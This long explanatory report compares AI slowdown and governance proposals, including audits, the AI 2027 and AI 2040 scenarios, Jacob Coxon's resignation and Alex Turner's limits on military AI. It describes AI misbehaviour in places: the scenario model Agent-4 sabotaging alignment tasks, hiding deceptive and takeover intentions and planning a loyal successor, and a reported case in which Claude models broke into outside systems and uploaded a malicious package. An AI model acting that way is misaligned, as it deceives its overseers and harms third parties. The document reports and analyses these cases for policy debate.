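Brundage's plan would not necessarily stop a lab from releasing a model that an auditor had found dangerous. He wrote that requiring government approval before deployment would "rarely if ever be the right approach". Miranda Bogen of CDT, who formerly led responsible-AI work at Meta, argues that outside testing alone won't make frontier models safe and wants audits that can change what companies do, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

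Brundage and his colleagues agree that audits need demanding standards and strong incentives, and acknowledge that existing laws contain few such standards. A lab could promise little in the framework SB 53 requires, pass an audit against that framework, and keep developing AI at full speed. Brundage and his colleagues would therefore also measure labs against industry best practice, though that may not be good enough if the whole industry is moving too fast.

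Audits could still make an agreed slowdown possible by showing each lab whether the others are keeping to it. Brundage hopes audits will lead competitors to trust a common set of standards, so that nobody can get ahead by cutting corners. But an auditor would need to be able to detect a large secret training run, an ability listed in the table under AAL-3. AAL-3 would be ready in early 2027 at the earliest, by the paper's estimate, so a pause agreed in late 2026 would have to rely on weaker checks.

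Brundage argued for preparing for a slowdown in a 2026 Guardian article, but people can support his audits without sharing that view. He thinks people can agree on audits while disagreeing about how fast AI will progress or whether it could cause human extinction. The paper's list of authors gives this some support, since it includes both Steven Adler, a critic of the race to AGI, and Dean Ball, a sceptic of most AI regulation, although the paper notes that its authors do not all endorse every claim in it.

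In *America First Meets Safety First* (April 2025), Brundage and Werner also urged President Trump to strike an "AI deal" with China. They accepted that both countries had logical economic and strategic reasons to compete, but warned that unchecked escalation by either could undermine global security. Aschenbrenner wanted America to win a commanding lead before it negotiated, whereas Brundage and Werner wanted Trump to seek a deal while the two countries were still competing fiercely.

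The highest assurance level is partly meant for such a deal. The United States and China are unlikely to give each other's officials deep access to their labs, so the paper suggests using independent auditors as intermediaries. China's data laws and American export controls could both hinder the auditors, and the paper does not address the political obstacles to auditing Chinese companies. When the authors wrote it, they knew of no Chinese model that outsiders had tested before release.

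## Daniel Kokotajlo's case for an agreed slowdown

Brundage designed his highest level of audit partly for a US-China agreement that nobody has yet negotiated. Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues have tried to work out what such an agreement would contain.

Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until he resigned in April 2024. He refused to sign the exit agreement, which put about $2 million of his equity at risk, but he eventually kept the equity. He now leads the AI Futures Project, which became known for a forecast and later turned to policy.

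### The fork in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American lab, OpenBrain, month by month. By September 2027, its newest system, Agent-4, is so good at AI research that the lab makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind.

OpenBrain's safety staff then find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. Copies of the model do better on some alignment tasks when the staff add random noise to them, as if Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to sabotage the tasks. Probes of its internal activity also keep picking up thoughts of deception and takeover, but none of this is conclusive. In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the New York Times, and a committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

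In the race ending, OpenBrain presses on. Agent-4 has been planning to build a successor loyal to itself and, in Semafor's summary, humanity does not survive. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, though it leaves Agent-4 running at first. OpenBrain cuts the links between copies of Agent-4, brings in dozens of outside researchers and questions the copies separately until they contradict one another. It then shuts Agent-4 down and builds a weaker model that reasons in plain English, so that people can read what it is planning. The new model speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4.

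OpenBrain loses its lead because of the slowdown. To restore it, the president uses emergency powers to shut down the AI projects of five other American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%. American and Chinese diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international inspectorate, but they reach no agreement because neither government wants to be seen giving in.

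The hopeful ending looks much like Aschenbrenner's plan, with a merged American project that slows down briefly for safety and then outpaces China. Kokotajlo and his co-authors did not recommend it. They wrote on the scenario's website, AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, that their aim was "predictive accuracy" and that they did not endorse many of the choices in either ending, though they did endorse choosing to slow down rather than race. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called the race ending the only realistic one and complained of "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending.

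### The agreement in "AI 2040"

AI Futures Project published its recommendation to governments 15 months later, in *AI 2040* (July 2026), and calls it Plan A. In this scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the US and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. Besides slowing research, the plan would force labs to be more open and would spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

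Scott Alexander, a co-author of the first scenario who also wrote parts of the second, set out the terms on his blog, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Each government assumes that the other will cheat if it can. They therefore agree on three things:

1. They jointly control the supply of new AI chips. Only a few companies design these chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments can order them to sell only to licensed customers and send inspectors to check.
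2. They find the chips that already exist. Large data centers use as much electricity as a city and are hard to hide, and sales records lead to most of the rest. The project estimates that this would account for 98.5% of them.
3. They move all these chips into licensed data centers, which each side's auditors can inspect and monitor.

Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba keep training and selling models, but only up to a capability ceiling that both governments raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, the governments hold the ceiling at roughly the level of the most brilliant people. Huge numbers of AI systems at that level then spend years working on alignment, inside data centers with connections so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries monitor them and report anything suspicious to people.

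The project would also make all AI research public, but keep model weights secret. It argues that openness would make cheating easier to spot, let more people judge whether a system is safe, and give companies less reason to look for breakthroughs that they would have to share.

### Why ten years, and how inspectors would check

The plan doesn't stop superintelligence for good, partly because arms agreements tend to break down. Alexander points to New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, which expired in 2026, and to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the United States left after less than three years. Another reason is that chips and algorithms keep improving, so a university's computers might one day be enough to train a dangerous system, and inspectors couldn't find every computer that powerful.

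The remaining 1.5% of chips also limit how long the agreement can last. "AI 2027" used a rule of thumb that a hidden cluster with 5% of the computing power does research about 5% as fast, so a cluster with 1.5% would need about 67 years to do one year's work. But the project estimates that under Plan A a secret military programme might need only a little over a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That is still long enough for the agreement to be useful.

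Inspectors also have to know what the visible chips are doing. Switching the chips off would be easy to verify but ruinously expensive. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the project, Marsh proposed developing equipment that lets a data center run approved models but not train new ones, so that its owner can keep earning money from it. A few thousand trained people would install and check the equipment. "AI 2027" describes another method, in which each chip is put in a sealed box with a device that reports how the chip's owner is using it. Both countries would help design the device, so that neither had to trust the other's engineering.

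If the agreement collapsed, each side would have vast numbers of chips ready to use, and the race could resume faster than before. The project's answer is "mutually assured compute destruction", a name that suggests both sides would lose their chips if the deal failed. The prospect of that loss might deter a government from quitting, but each government would have to leave its most valuable industry open to attack.

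### Limits on American labs

After the "Pacing the Frontier" petition in July, Kokotajlo's colleagues spent about a week working out what the US government could do without China. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers four options that the group calls tentative. All four are meant to limit recursive self-improvement by controlling what labs do with their chips or their models.

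The crudest option is a temporary pause, in which labs may use their chips only to run existing models for customers. The second would let some research continue, but labs would have to devote at least 70% of their computing power to serving customers and 25% to published safety research. A lab with 100,000 chips would have at most 5,000 left for making its models more capable.

Labs would have to publish their safety research because regulators can't reliably tell it from research that makes models more powerful. A lab that used its 25,000 safety chips to make its models more powerful would pay for all the work and give the results to its competitors. But a lab that has to publish everything may keep its best methods out of its safety experiments, which would make the experiments less relevant to its real systems. The project would therefore start with a 5% share and let labs withhold some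 details, such as the design of a model.

Under the third option, labs could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. If a lab finished a model in January, the public could use it at once, but the lab's own researchers would have to wait until October. People outside the lab would get some experience of each model before the lab used it to help build the next one. The wait would also delay any attempt by a model to sabotage its successor.

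The last option, which the group likes best in principle, limits risk directly. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a lab's work leads to an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would set a maximum, perhaps 1% a month. The group admits that this is "enormously high". American aviation regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. If three labs each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, and the risks were independent, the chance of a takeover would be about 42%:

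1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 0.42

That is close to the 40% the group uses in its own example, compared with 75% at full speed. These figures are illustrations, not measurements, but they reflect the group's view that America could gain little safety by acting alone.

A risk limit would also depend on the assessors' judgment. Labs would press them for lower estimates, and a government could use high estimates to punish a company it disliked. A fixed share of computing power is harder to abuse because it applies to every lab equally, but it slows progress most at the beginning, when extra time is least useful.

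### Where he parts from Aschenbrenner

Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner agree on much of what is coming.

| Premise | Aschenbrenner | Kokotajlo and the AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| When AI can do an AI researcher's job | By 2027 | Likely in 2027, on the November 2026 forecast |
| Time from there to superintelligence | About a year | A few months in "AI 2027" |
| Whether labs can stop China stealing their models | Not yet | Not yet |
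| Whether an American lead gives enough time to make AI safe | Probably, if the lead is about two years | No, though it would reduce the risk |
| Whether secret cheating on a treaty would succeed | Yes, within months | Not for about a decade, if inspectors track nearly all chips |
| When to negotiate | After America has a clear lead | As soon as possible |

Aschenbrenner and the project agree about the threat of theft but draw different lessons from it. Aschenbrenner wants to secure the labs and keep developing AI without slowing down. The project points out that, until the labs are secure, China could steal each new capability soon after America develops it, so racing gains little. It thinks America might even end up further ahead if it slowed research and put the effort into security.

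Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo disagree more deeply about alignment. Aschenbrenner was optimistic about extending existing methods, given a few months' delay at the right moment. Kokotajlo doubts that those methods will solve the problem in time, according to the summary of a July 2026 interview by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). If he is right, a two-year lead is too short however well America uses it, and only an agreement that binds China can provide the rest of the time needed.

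They also disagree about cheating. Winning by secretly breaking a treaty, as Aschenbrenner feared, is much harder if dangerous AI needs enormous numbers of chips, because inspectors can count them, but it is easy if somebody finds a far more efficient way to train AI. In a discussion of Plan A under AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic argued that researchers would probably find and publish such a method, and that the plan should restrict what they may share. Supporters replied that the plan already includes substantial efforts to slow progress in algorithms, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

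The critic is right that publishing all AI research would also give it to anyone with hidden chips. The project accepts this weakness because it expects openness to discourage the research in the first place, and the whole agreement depends heavily on that expectation being correct.

Marsh argues that negotiating later, as Aschenbrenner proposes, would mean doing so after years of chip production in a hostile atmosphere, when there would be more chips to find and less reason to believe the other side's figures. Marsh reports that opinion within the project is divided on export controls, which Aschenbrenner and Amodei both favour. The controls give China more reason to want a deal and America less.

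### The forecasts

Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. "AI 2027" depicted AI matching the best human programmers in March 2027, although its authors later stressed that 2027 was their most likely year for AGI and that their median estimates were somewhat later. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median estimate for fully automated coding was late 2029. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought it forward to mid-2028. Coding counts as fully automated when a lab would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

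"Q3.5 Timelines Update", published in November 2026, sharply shortened the project's forecasts. All its forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one lab.

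Those forecasts come from a small group whose members share a model and many assumptions, so their agreement with one another is weaker evidence than it looks. But if the forecasts are right, Plan A has become harder to carry out. Alexander wrote in July that the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. If engineers started now, it would be ready between late 2027 and late 2028, quite possibly after AI had taken over the research that the plan is supposed to slow. Governments would then have to begin with something cruder, such as switching chips off.

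Anthropic's six-week training delay shows how hard it is for a single company to gain time. The project's forecasters modelled it as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, around 6% of the delay. The estimate is small partly because Anthropic delayed one large training run but continued smaller-scale research, so its staff and their AI assistants could keep improving the methods for the next model. OpenAI and Google also did not pause, and either could reach a dangerous capability first. A limit on how much computing power every lab may spend on smaller-scale research would address both problems.

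### Whether China or America would agree

Alexander gives two reasons why China might accept. Its leaders have their own fears about social disruption and loss of control, and because they are losing the race, an enforced tie would improve their position. Salib objected to Amodei's plan on the grounds that China will never sign an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. A tie would meet that objection because America would give up first place.

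That makes Washington at least as large an obstacle. Vice President JD Vance has read "AI 2027". When the columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. President Trump has since rejected even Amodei's much milder proposal. A commenter on Plan A's announcement doubted that politicians would ever see AI and China as a single problem, and thought that a government frightened enough to sign such a deal would be more likely to take over the AI companies than to leave them in private hands, an outcome close to Aschenbrenner's "Project".

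After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US and China planned a dialogue on reducing AI risks. Earlier talks, in Geneva in 2024, had stalled. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) urged the two governments to have technical experts exchange good practice on matters such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems, and not to negotiate over export controls or seek an arms-control-style treaty. A government's willingness to exchange practices on cyberattacks is weak evidence that it would let the other's inspectors into its data centers.

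Even governments willing to slow down would lack some of the tools to verify an agreement. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) found that checking compliance in large data centers looked possible within a few years, given serious effort. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that the effort has hardly begun. He notes that, by the project's own assessment, many essential systems do not exist, and important work on inspections and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule. Yet the scenario goes from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. He adds that each side would still have to trust the other's initial declaration of its chips and believe that inspectors had not come to spy.

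Friedman also thinks the plan treats Taiwan as a side issue. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and China claims it as its territory, so joint control over the island's factories would raise the most dangerous question in the relationship at the start of the talks.

Even so, some campaigners want a stricter treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal from MIRI, would postpone superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, and acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. The AI Futures Project includes a longer halt, called Plan S, among its own alternatives. In the discussion of Plan A, someone replying for the project conceded that Plan S "might even be better".

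If China refuses, the project would have America slow down for a while anyway. It puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American labs stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying their models and methods. Washington could speed up again if China drew close. To do that safely, it would need to know how capable China's secret models were and restart American labs before they lost the lead. The project's original dispute with Aschenbrenner would then return, with less time to settle it.

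## Jacob Coxon's call to delay self-improving AI

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in seven posts on X, accusing it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wants the labs to delay recursive self-improvement together. He admires "AI 2027" and "AI 2040", according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*, but his own proposals are much less detailed. Most of what he has said about how the labs might coordinate a delay comes from interviews he gave the week he resigned.

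Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton who had studied mathematics, joined OpenAI in 2023, where his projects included GPT-4o. He moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety and left after four months, giving up his shares there because they had not vested. He still has equity in OpenAI. During his three years at the two companies, he worked on pretraining research, which makes models more capable, and had no special role in making them safe.

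Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, thought this sacrifice protected Coxon from the charge that he would profit from Anthropic's stock market listing. He could still profit from his OpenAI shares, because OpenAI is preparing to list too, reportedly at more than $1 trillion. But a ban on improving models would probably make those shares less valuable, so his proposal mostly runs against his financial interest.

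### What he saw and what he expects

In his most quoted line, Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". In the posts, which Mathrubhumi reprinted, he said that executives and senior researchers speak carefully to the press but tell him privately that they are afraid. He told ABC News, in *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026), that staff throughout the company discussed the big risks about twice a week, and that these discussions had become more frequent in recent months.

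He also compared his two employers, writing that many people at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic's staff, he wrote, understood the stakes but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, "so they must do it themselves, despite the risk". Amodei and his colleagues founded Anthropic on a similar argument.

Coxon wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. But he told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" of the two and that he did not think it was cutting corners (Gonzales, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Quits*). The Future of Life Institute found a smaller gap that summer, giving Anthropic a C+ overall and OpenAI a C, with a D+ for both on existential safety.

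Coxon's statements are consistent if he thinks it is irresponsible to join the race at all, however careful the company is. In that case, his charge against Anthropic concerns a strategy the company describes openly and does not depend on anything he saw go wrong there, so readers can judge it without relying on his word.

Coxon expects competition to make labs "skip steps in the oversight process", he told Axios. He doesn't think today's AI threatens civilisation, but he fears that systems able to improve themselves could become capable enough to refuse commands. In a Wall Street Journal interview carried by To Vima, he said that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already".

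The day after Coxon resigned, Anthropic published an assessment that partly supports his concern about oversight. It covered four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests that staff had connected to the internet by mistake. One happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, while gathering records to share with METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

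In another of the incidents, the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic first said its models seemed to believe the systems they attacked were part of the test. It later called that claim too strong, because Claude had discounted or misread signs that it was on the real internet and had carried on despite the possible harm.

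When researchers reran the Mythos 5 case, stronger hints that the internet was real made little difference. When they told the model plainly that its actions were affecting real systems, it mostly stopped and never uploaded the package, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it. Anthropic took months to notice one break-in, which supports Coxon's point about monitoring. But the case is weak evidence that a more capable successor would refuse orders, because the model mostly stopped once it was told clearly that the systems were real.

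### Why he thinks no lab can do it alone

Coxon told the Journal that safety trade-offs were inevitable while companies competed with one another and with Chinese rivals. He had found Anthropic's safety work earnest, but he concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people across a range of tasks unless governments stepped in or the industry slowed down together.

Anthropic also believes that competition limits what one lab can do, but it concludes that it should stay at the frontier. Coxon thinks that choice needs a much stronger justification. He wrote that trying to solve alignment at top speed "should require extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". If the labs could still agree on a delay, Anthropic's argument that it has to race would fail.

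Coxon was optimistic about a delay because incidents such as the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American labs "more viable". Events that week partly supported his optimism. Amodei called for pacing four days after Coxon resigned, and Altman agreed the same day, but President Trump rejected the idea.

He also objects to companies making the decision alone. He wrote that entering the "endgame" was a gamble that "should not be launched from a private company's Slack". He told the Journal it was "kind of insane" that this work was happening on engineers' laptops in San Francisco instead of in a desert bunker like the Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner made a similar comparison when he argued for a government project to outrace China, but Coxon has not asked for such a project.

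Coxon told Axios that there was "maybe excessive paranoia" about China inside the industry, which could help people justify pushing ahead. He said the same about the fear of OpenAI. He objects that fear of rivals makes the case for speed look stronger than it is, but he does not deny that there is a race with China, and he wrote that the world was not on track to prevent a global one. He has seen how colleagues use rivals to argue for speed, but he gained no special knowledge from pretraining research of how close China is or what its government would agree to.

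### How specific the proposal is

Coxon suggested to WIRED that Anthropic and OpenAI could start by agreeing to restrict recursive self-improvement, and that wider international agreements might follow. He had written in his posts that preventing a global race "may require costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

A limit on self-improvement might let a lab keep training better models as long as people did most of the research, while a ban on improving capabilities would stop that too. Even the narrower limit would need a definition of self-improvement, which Coxon has not given. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so somebody would have to decide where ordinary programming help ends and self-improvement begins.

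Coxon has not said how long a delay should last, what would end it, who would inspect the companies, or what the penalty for cheating would be. An agreement between only two companies would leave Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI free to overtake them. A delay longer than America's lead over China would need Chinese cooperation or a decision to give up that lead. By contrast, Kokotajlo's colleagues have drafted limits that a regulator could measure, such as a maximum share of a lab's computing power.

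### Colleagues who agreed about the danger

According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), companies had mostly said nothing about earlier resignations. This time, senior staff supported much of what Coxon had said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade, a longer period than Coxon's, which ends in 2030.

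Hubinger added that he considered the risk from current models low. He worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, as City AM reported in *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He fears the same development that Coxon wants to delay, but he did not call for a delay in his published reply, and he stayed at the company.

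Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight research team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. He said researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He said companies kept going because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Joe Benton, another Anthropic researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

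These replies are good evidence that Coxon described his colleagues' beliefs correctly, but weaker evidence that the beliefs are true, since Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate. His estimate is not unusual in the field, however. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, cited a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. The figure rose to 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI.

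Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution". He favoured a voluntary slowdown and binding rules for every company, but he also argued that researchers would need more powerful AI to make later systems safe. OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August.

Amodei told CNN on 13 September, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". Coxon told ABC News that Amodei's essay on pacing was "a substantial step" towards the slowdown he wanted, and Anthropic told WIRED that developers could benefit from legally enforceable ways to coordinate. paddo notes that the essay rules out a general halt to training, but overstates the difference by arguing that the two men agree only about the danger and that Amodei prescribed "the opposite" remedy. They do differ in that Amodei will keep building while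 he looks for an agreement, whereas Coxon thinks no company should enter the final stage without one.

### One warning and several bills

Solender (2026) wrote in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that within three days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. They did not agree on what that action should be.

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, used the warning to support the strictest bill. He and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, proposed to ban superintelligence permanently and pause model development until a regulator had set new rules. The Journal reported that they had introduced the bill the week before Coxon resigned, but Sanders said afterwards that they would introduce it "soon". Either way, they were already working on the bill, so Coxon drew attention to it rather than inspiring it.

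The bill also goes further than Coxon did. He suggested that a temporary ban might be necessary, and he remains enthusiastic about what AI could do for biology and medicine.

Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, drew a much milder conclusion. His bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require developers to give any AI system a "kill switch" that a person can activate. That addresses Coxon's fear of systems that refuse commands, but it would let labs pursue recursive self-improvement at any speed. The switch also only helps if someone knows that a system needs switching off, and Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident. Moran responded to the week's warnings by writing that "we need AI to flourish" and called for prudent policymaking.

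Other members wanted Congress to study the problem first. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI, which Lieu had also suggested privately to Democratic leaders. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, called for a special session.

Neither bill had good prospects as of September 2026. Sanders and Casar were still promising to introduce theirs, and Lieu was still promoting his. The House had only four session days left before the November elections, and its Republican leaders showed no sign of treating AI risk as urgent. Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centers, while many Democrats were already talking about what they would do in 2027. Any bill that Congress does not pass by early January will lapse, and the same deadline applies to Grassley's whistleblower bill.

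Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who had spent the previous year trying to stop states from regulating AI, called the risk "scary as hell". The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) named Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune as sponsors of a bill that would let federal regulators demand safety tests and block catastrophically dangerous models. This report remains unconfirmed. The article gives no title or number for the bill, and Solender's account of the proposals, published the day before, does not include it.

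In Britain, the former minister Darren Jones used the same warnings to argue for an international treaty on superintelligence. He wrote that the debate ranged from the end of humanity to claims of "marketing hype", and that governments had to step in either way.

### Doubts and replies

Forlini mainly criticized Coxon for offering no proof and nothing specific for the public or regulators to act on. He had not published emails, described a case in which executives ignored a warning, or suggested legislation. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", which she expected to produce "terrible policy". Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, because he had not revealed any private information about their practices.

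Krietzberg is right about that, and Coxon has acknowledged that he disclosed no secrets about what AI leaders believe. Whistleblower laws would therefore have done little for him. He answered Lorenz in an interview with Time, calling the word "doomer" "kind of insane" when the labs' own chief executives voice such fears in public. His answer rebuts the suggestion that his fears are eccentric, but it doesn't supply the examples of negligence she had asked for. The companies' own reports on their escaped or misdirected agents come closer to providing them, but they describe failures of testing and containment and do not show executives overruling their safety staff.

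Sceptics also noticed that the Journal published its interview 18 minutes before his first post, and that three accounts focused on AI policy shared the post within the next 15 minutes. Coxon told ABC News he "wasn't actually hoping for any big response". He had clearly arranged some publicity, as people who resign in protest often do, but that doesn't affect whether he is right.

Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a very similar warning, his post got about 6 million. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) attributes the difference partly to public anger about data centers. It also cites research on "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience does not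 show whether he is right. Coxon attributed his reach to timing, because he posted after a summer in which AI agents had repeatedly escaped their test environments.

Some members of Congress discounted the warning because it was so extreme. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, told Solender "I think he's wrong" and said that people who make such predictions usually damage their own credibility. The lawmaker still supported a select committee, partly because it would spare their staff from having to learn about AI.

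In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalled hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. The engineer was wrong about the date. AI now does far more of the labs' research than it did then, so the same prediction is more plausible in 2026, but the episode is a reason to be careful with short deadlines from insiders. Coxon's deadline is the end of 2027, though he said only that things "could" be out of control by then, so he would not be proved wrong if they were not.

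## Alex Turner's campaign for limits on military use

Alex Turner, a safety researcher, left Google DeepMind three months before Coxon resigned. He spent the spring of 2026 trying to stop Google from supplying its Gemini models to the Pentagon without binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Unlike Coxon, who fears systems that the labs have not built yet, Turner objected to what the American government could do with systems they already sell.

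Most of the story comes from Turner's essay *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, posted on 15 July 2026. Press reports confirm parts of it, and his proposal is public. But much of his account rests on private messages and conversations that readers cannot check, and he declined to describe the most important one, a lunch with Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean.

### From immigration enforcement to the Pentagon

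In January 2026, federal agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Renée Good and Alex Pretti. Turner learned that Google sold cloud services to parts of the Department of Homeland Security, which employed the agents, and set out to stop the sales. A large staff petition had already failed. He guessed that Google could withstand losing 100 research engineers but not a few star researchers, so he approached Dean, who co-leads the Gemini project and had publicly condemned Pretti's killing. Dean suggested that he write to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and to the heads of DeepMind and Google Cloud. Turner did, but none of them replied.

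The campaign soon widened. In January, the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had decided that its AI contracts must permit "any lawful use" within 180 days, according to Carahsoft's *Guidance Department of War AI Strategy*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept, and the company refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Turner expected Google to face the same demand and wanted it to refuse too.

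Turner organised a petition asking Dean to stand firm on limits to military use. He counted about 250 signatures within a day or two; Fortune (2026), citing the New York Times, reported more than 100. In March, at Turner's urging, Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. The best outside evidence that Turner had any effect is a Times article he quotes, which reported that the Google signatures had added to officials' fears that the company might later back out of a deal.

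He got less help from outside Google. Stuart Russell, who has campaigned against autonomous weapons for over a decade, agreed onstage at a February conference to seek a statement from the association he chairs and promised a poll of its members. Turner says neither appeared.

Senior managers kept assuring Turner that Google would not sign. He didn't believe them and used his vacation days to write a 25-page counteroffer. Over lunch in March he suggested that Dean lead the review body the document described, but Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April he messaged Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the document. Their junior colleagues seemed enthusiastic but said he would wait months for an answer. He never heard back from the senior staff.

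Google signed the contract in late April, despite objections from more than 600 employees in an open letter. Turner left on 9 June. In a shorter article, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he argued that Dean and Hassabis appeared to have broken a 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. He also guessed that Dean had never threatened to resign, because otherwise the contract would contain some binding limits. That inference is shaky, since Google could have refused such limits even if Dean had made the threat. Dean left the company that summer, though Turner acknowledges that no public information connects this with the deal.

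### The two limits

Turner published *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, a version of his proposal that any AI company could adopt. Its first standard, on the use of force, would bar the company's AI from being part of a system that selects and attacks targets unless an identifiable, accountable person makes an independent judgment about each attack. Merely clicking "approve" would not count as an independent judgment.

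If a system sends one officer 600 recommended targets in an hour, the officer has six seconds for each. That would seem to satisfy the "five-second rule" that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to adopt, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). It would probably fail Turner's test, because nobody can weigh the risk to civilians in six seconds. Turner set no minimum time, and wanted reviewers to consider how complex each decision was and how good the officer's information was. His proposal would exempt defences that shoot down incoming missiles, logistics, and research that involves no live targets.

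The second standard covers surveillance. The AI could not turn bulk data into profiles or risk scores of individuals unless investigators already had specific facts about each person. For example, an agency could not buy a city's phone-location records and ask Gemini to list everyone who had attended a protest. It could use the AI to study a named suspect, but a judge would first have to approve if the suspect was American or in the United States. The rules would be looser abroad, especially in war zones, where the military could use the AI to identify unknown people as long as a person judged any attack that followed.

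Both standards would apply to police and immigration agencies as well as the armed forces. They would not cover ordinary cloud storage and computing, so they would not have ended all the sales that prompted Turner's campaign.

### How the company would enforce them

Turner's enforcement plan would require the company to host the model itself or keep a live connection to the customer's servers for any work that might fall under either standard. The company would monitor use and be able to suspend service within 72 hours if it had reason to suspect a violation. Servers cut off from outside networks could run only narrow models for tasks such as translation. Those models would have their other abilities removed as far as possible, and their licences would expire after a year.

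A seven-person body would review contracts. Four members would come from AI research and two from the teams that sell to or work with government, and the seventh would be an outside specialist, such as a lawyer. Reviewers would have ten working days to examine a sensitive contract before the company signed it, plus ten more if needed. If the government insisted on "all lawful use", the company would ask to see the legal memos explaining why the intended uses were lawful, and a neutral auditor would verify compliance.

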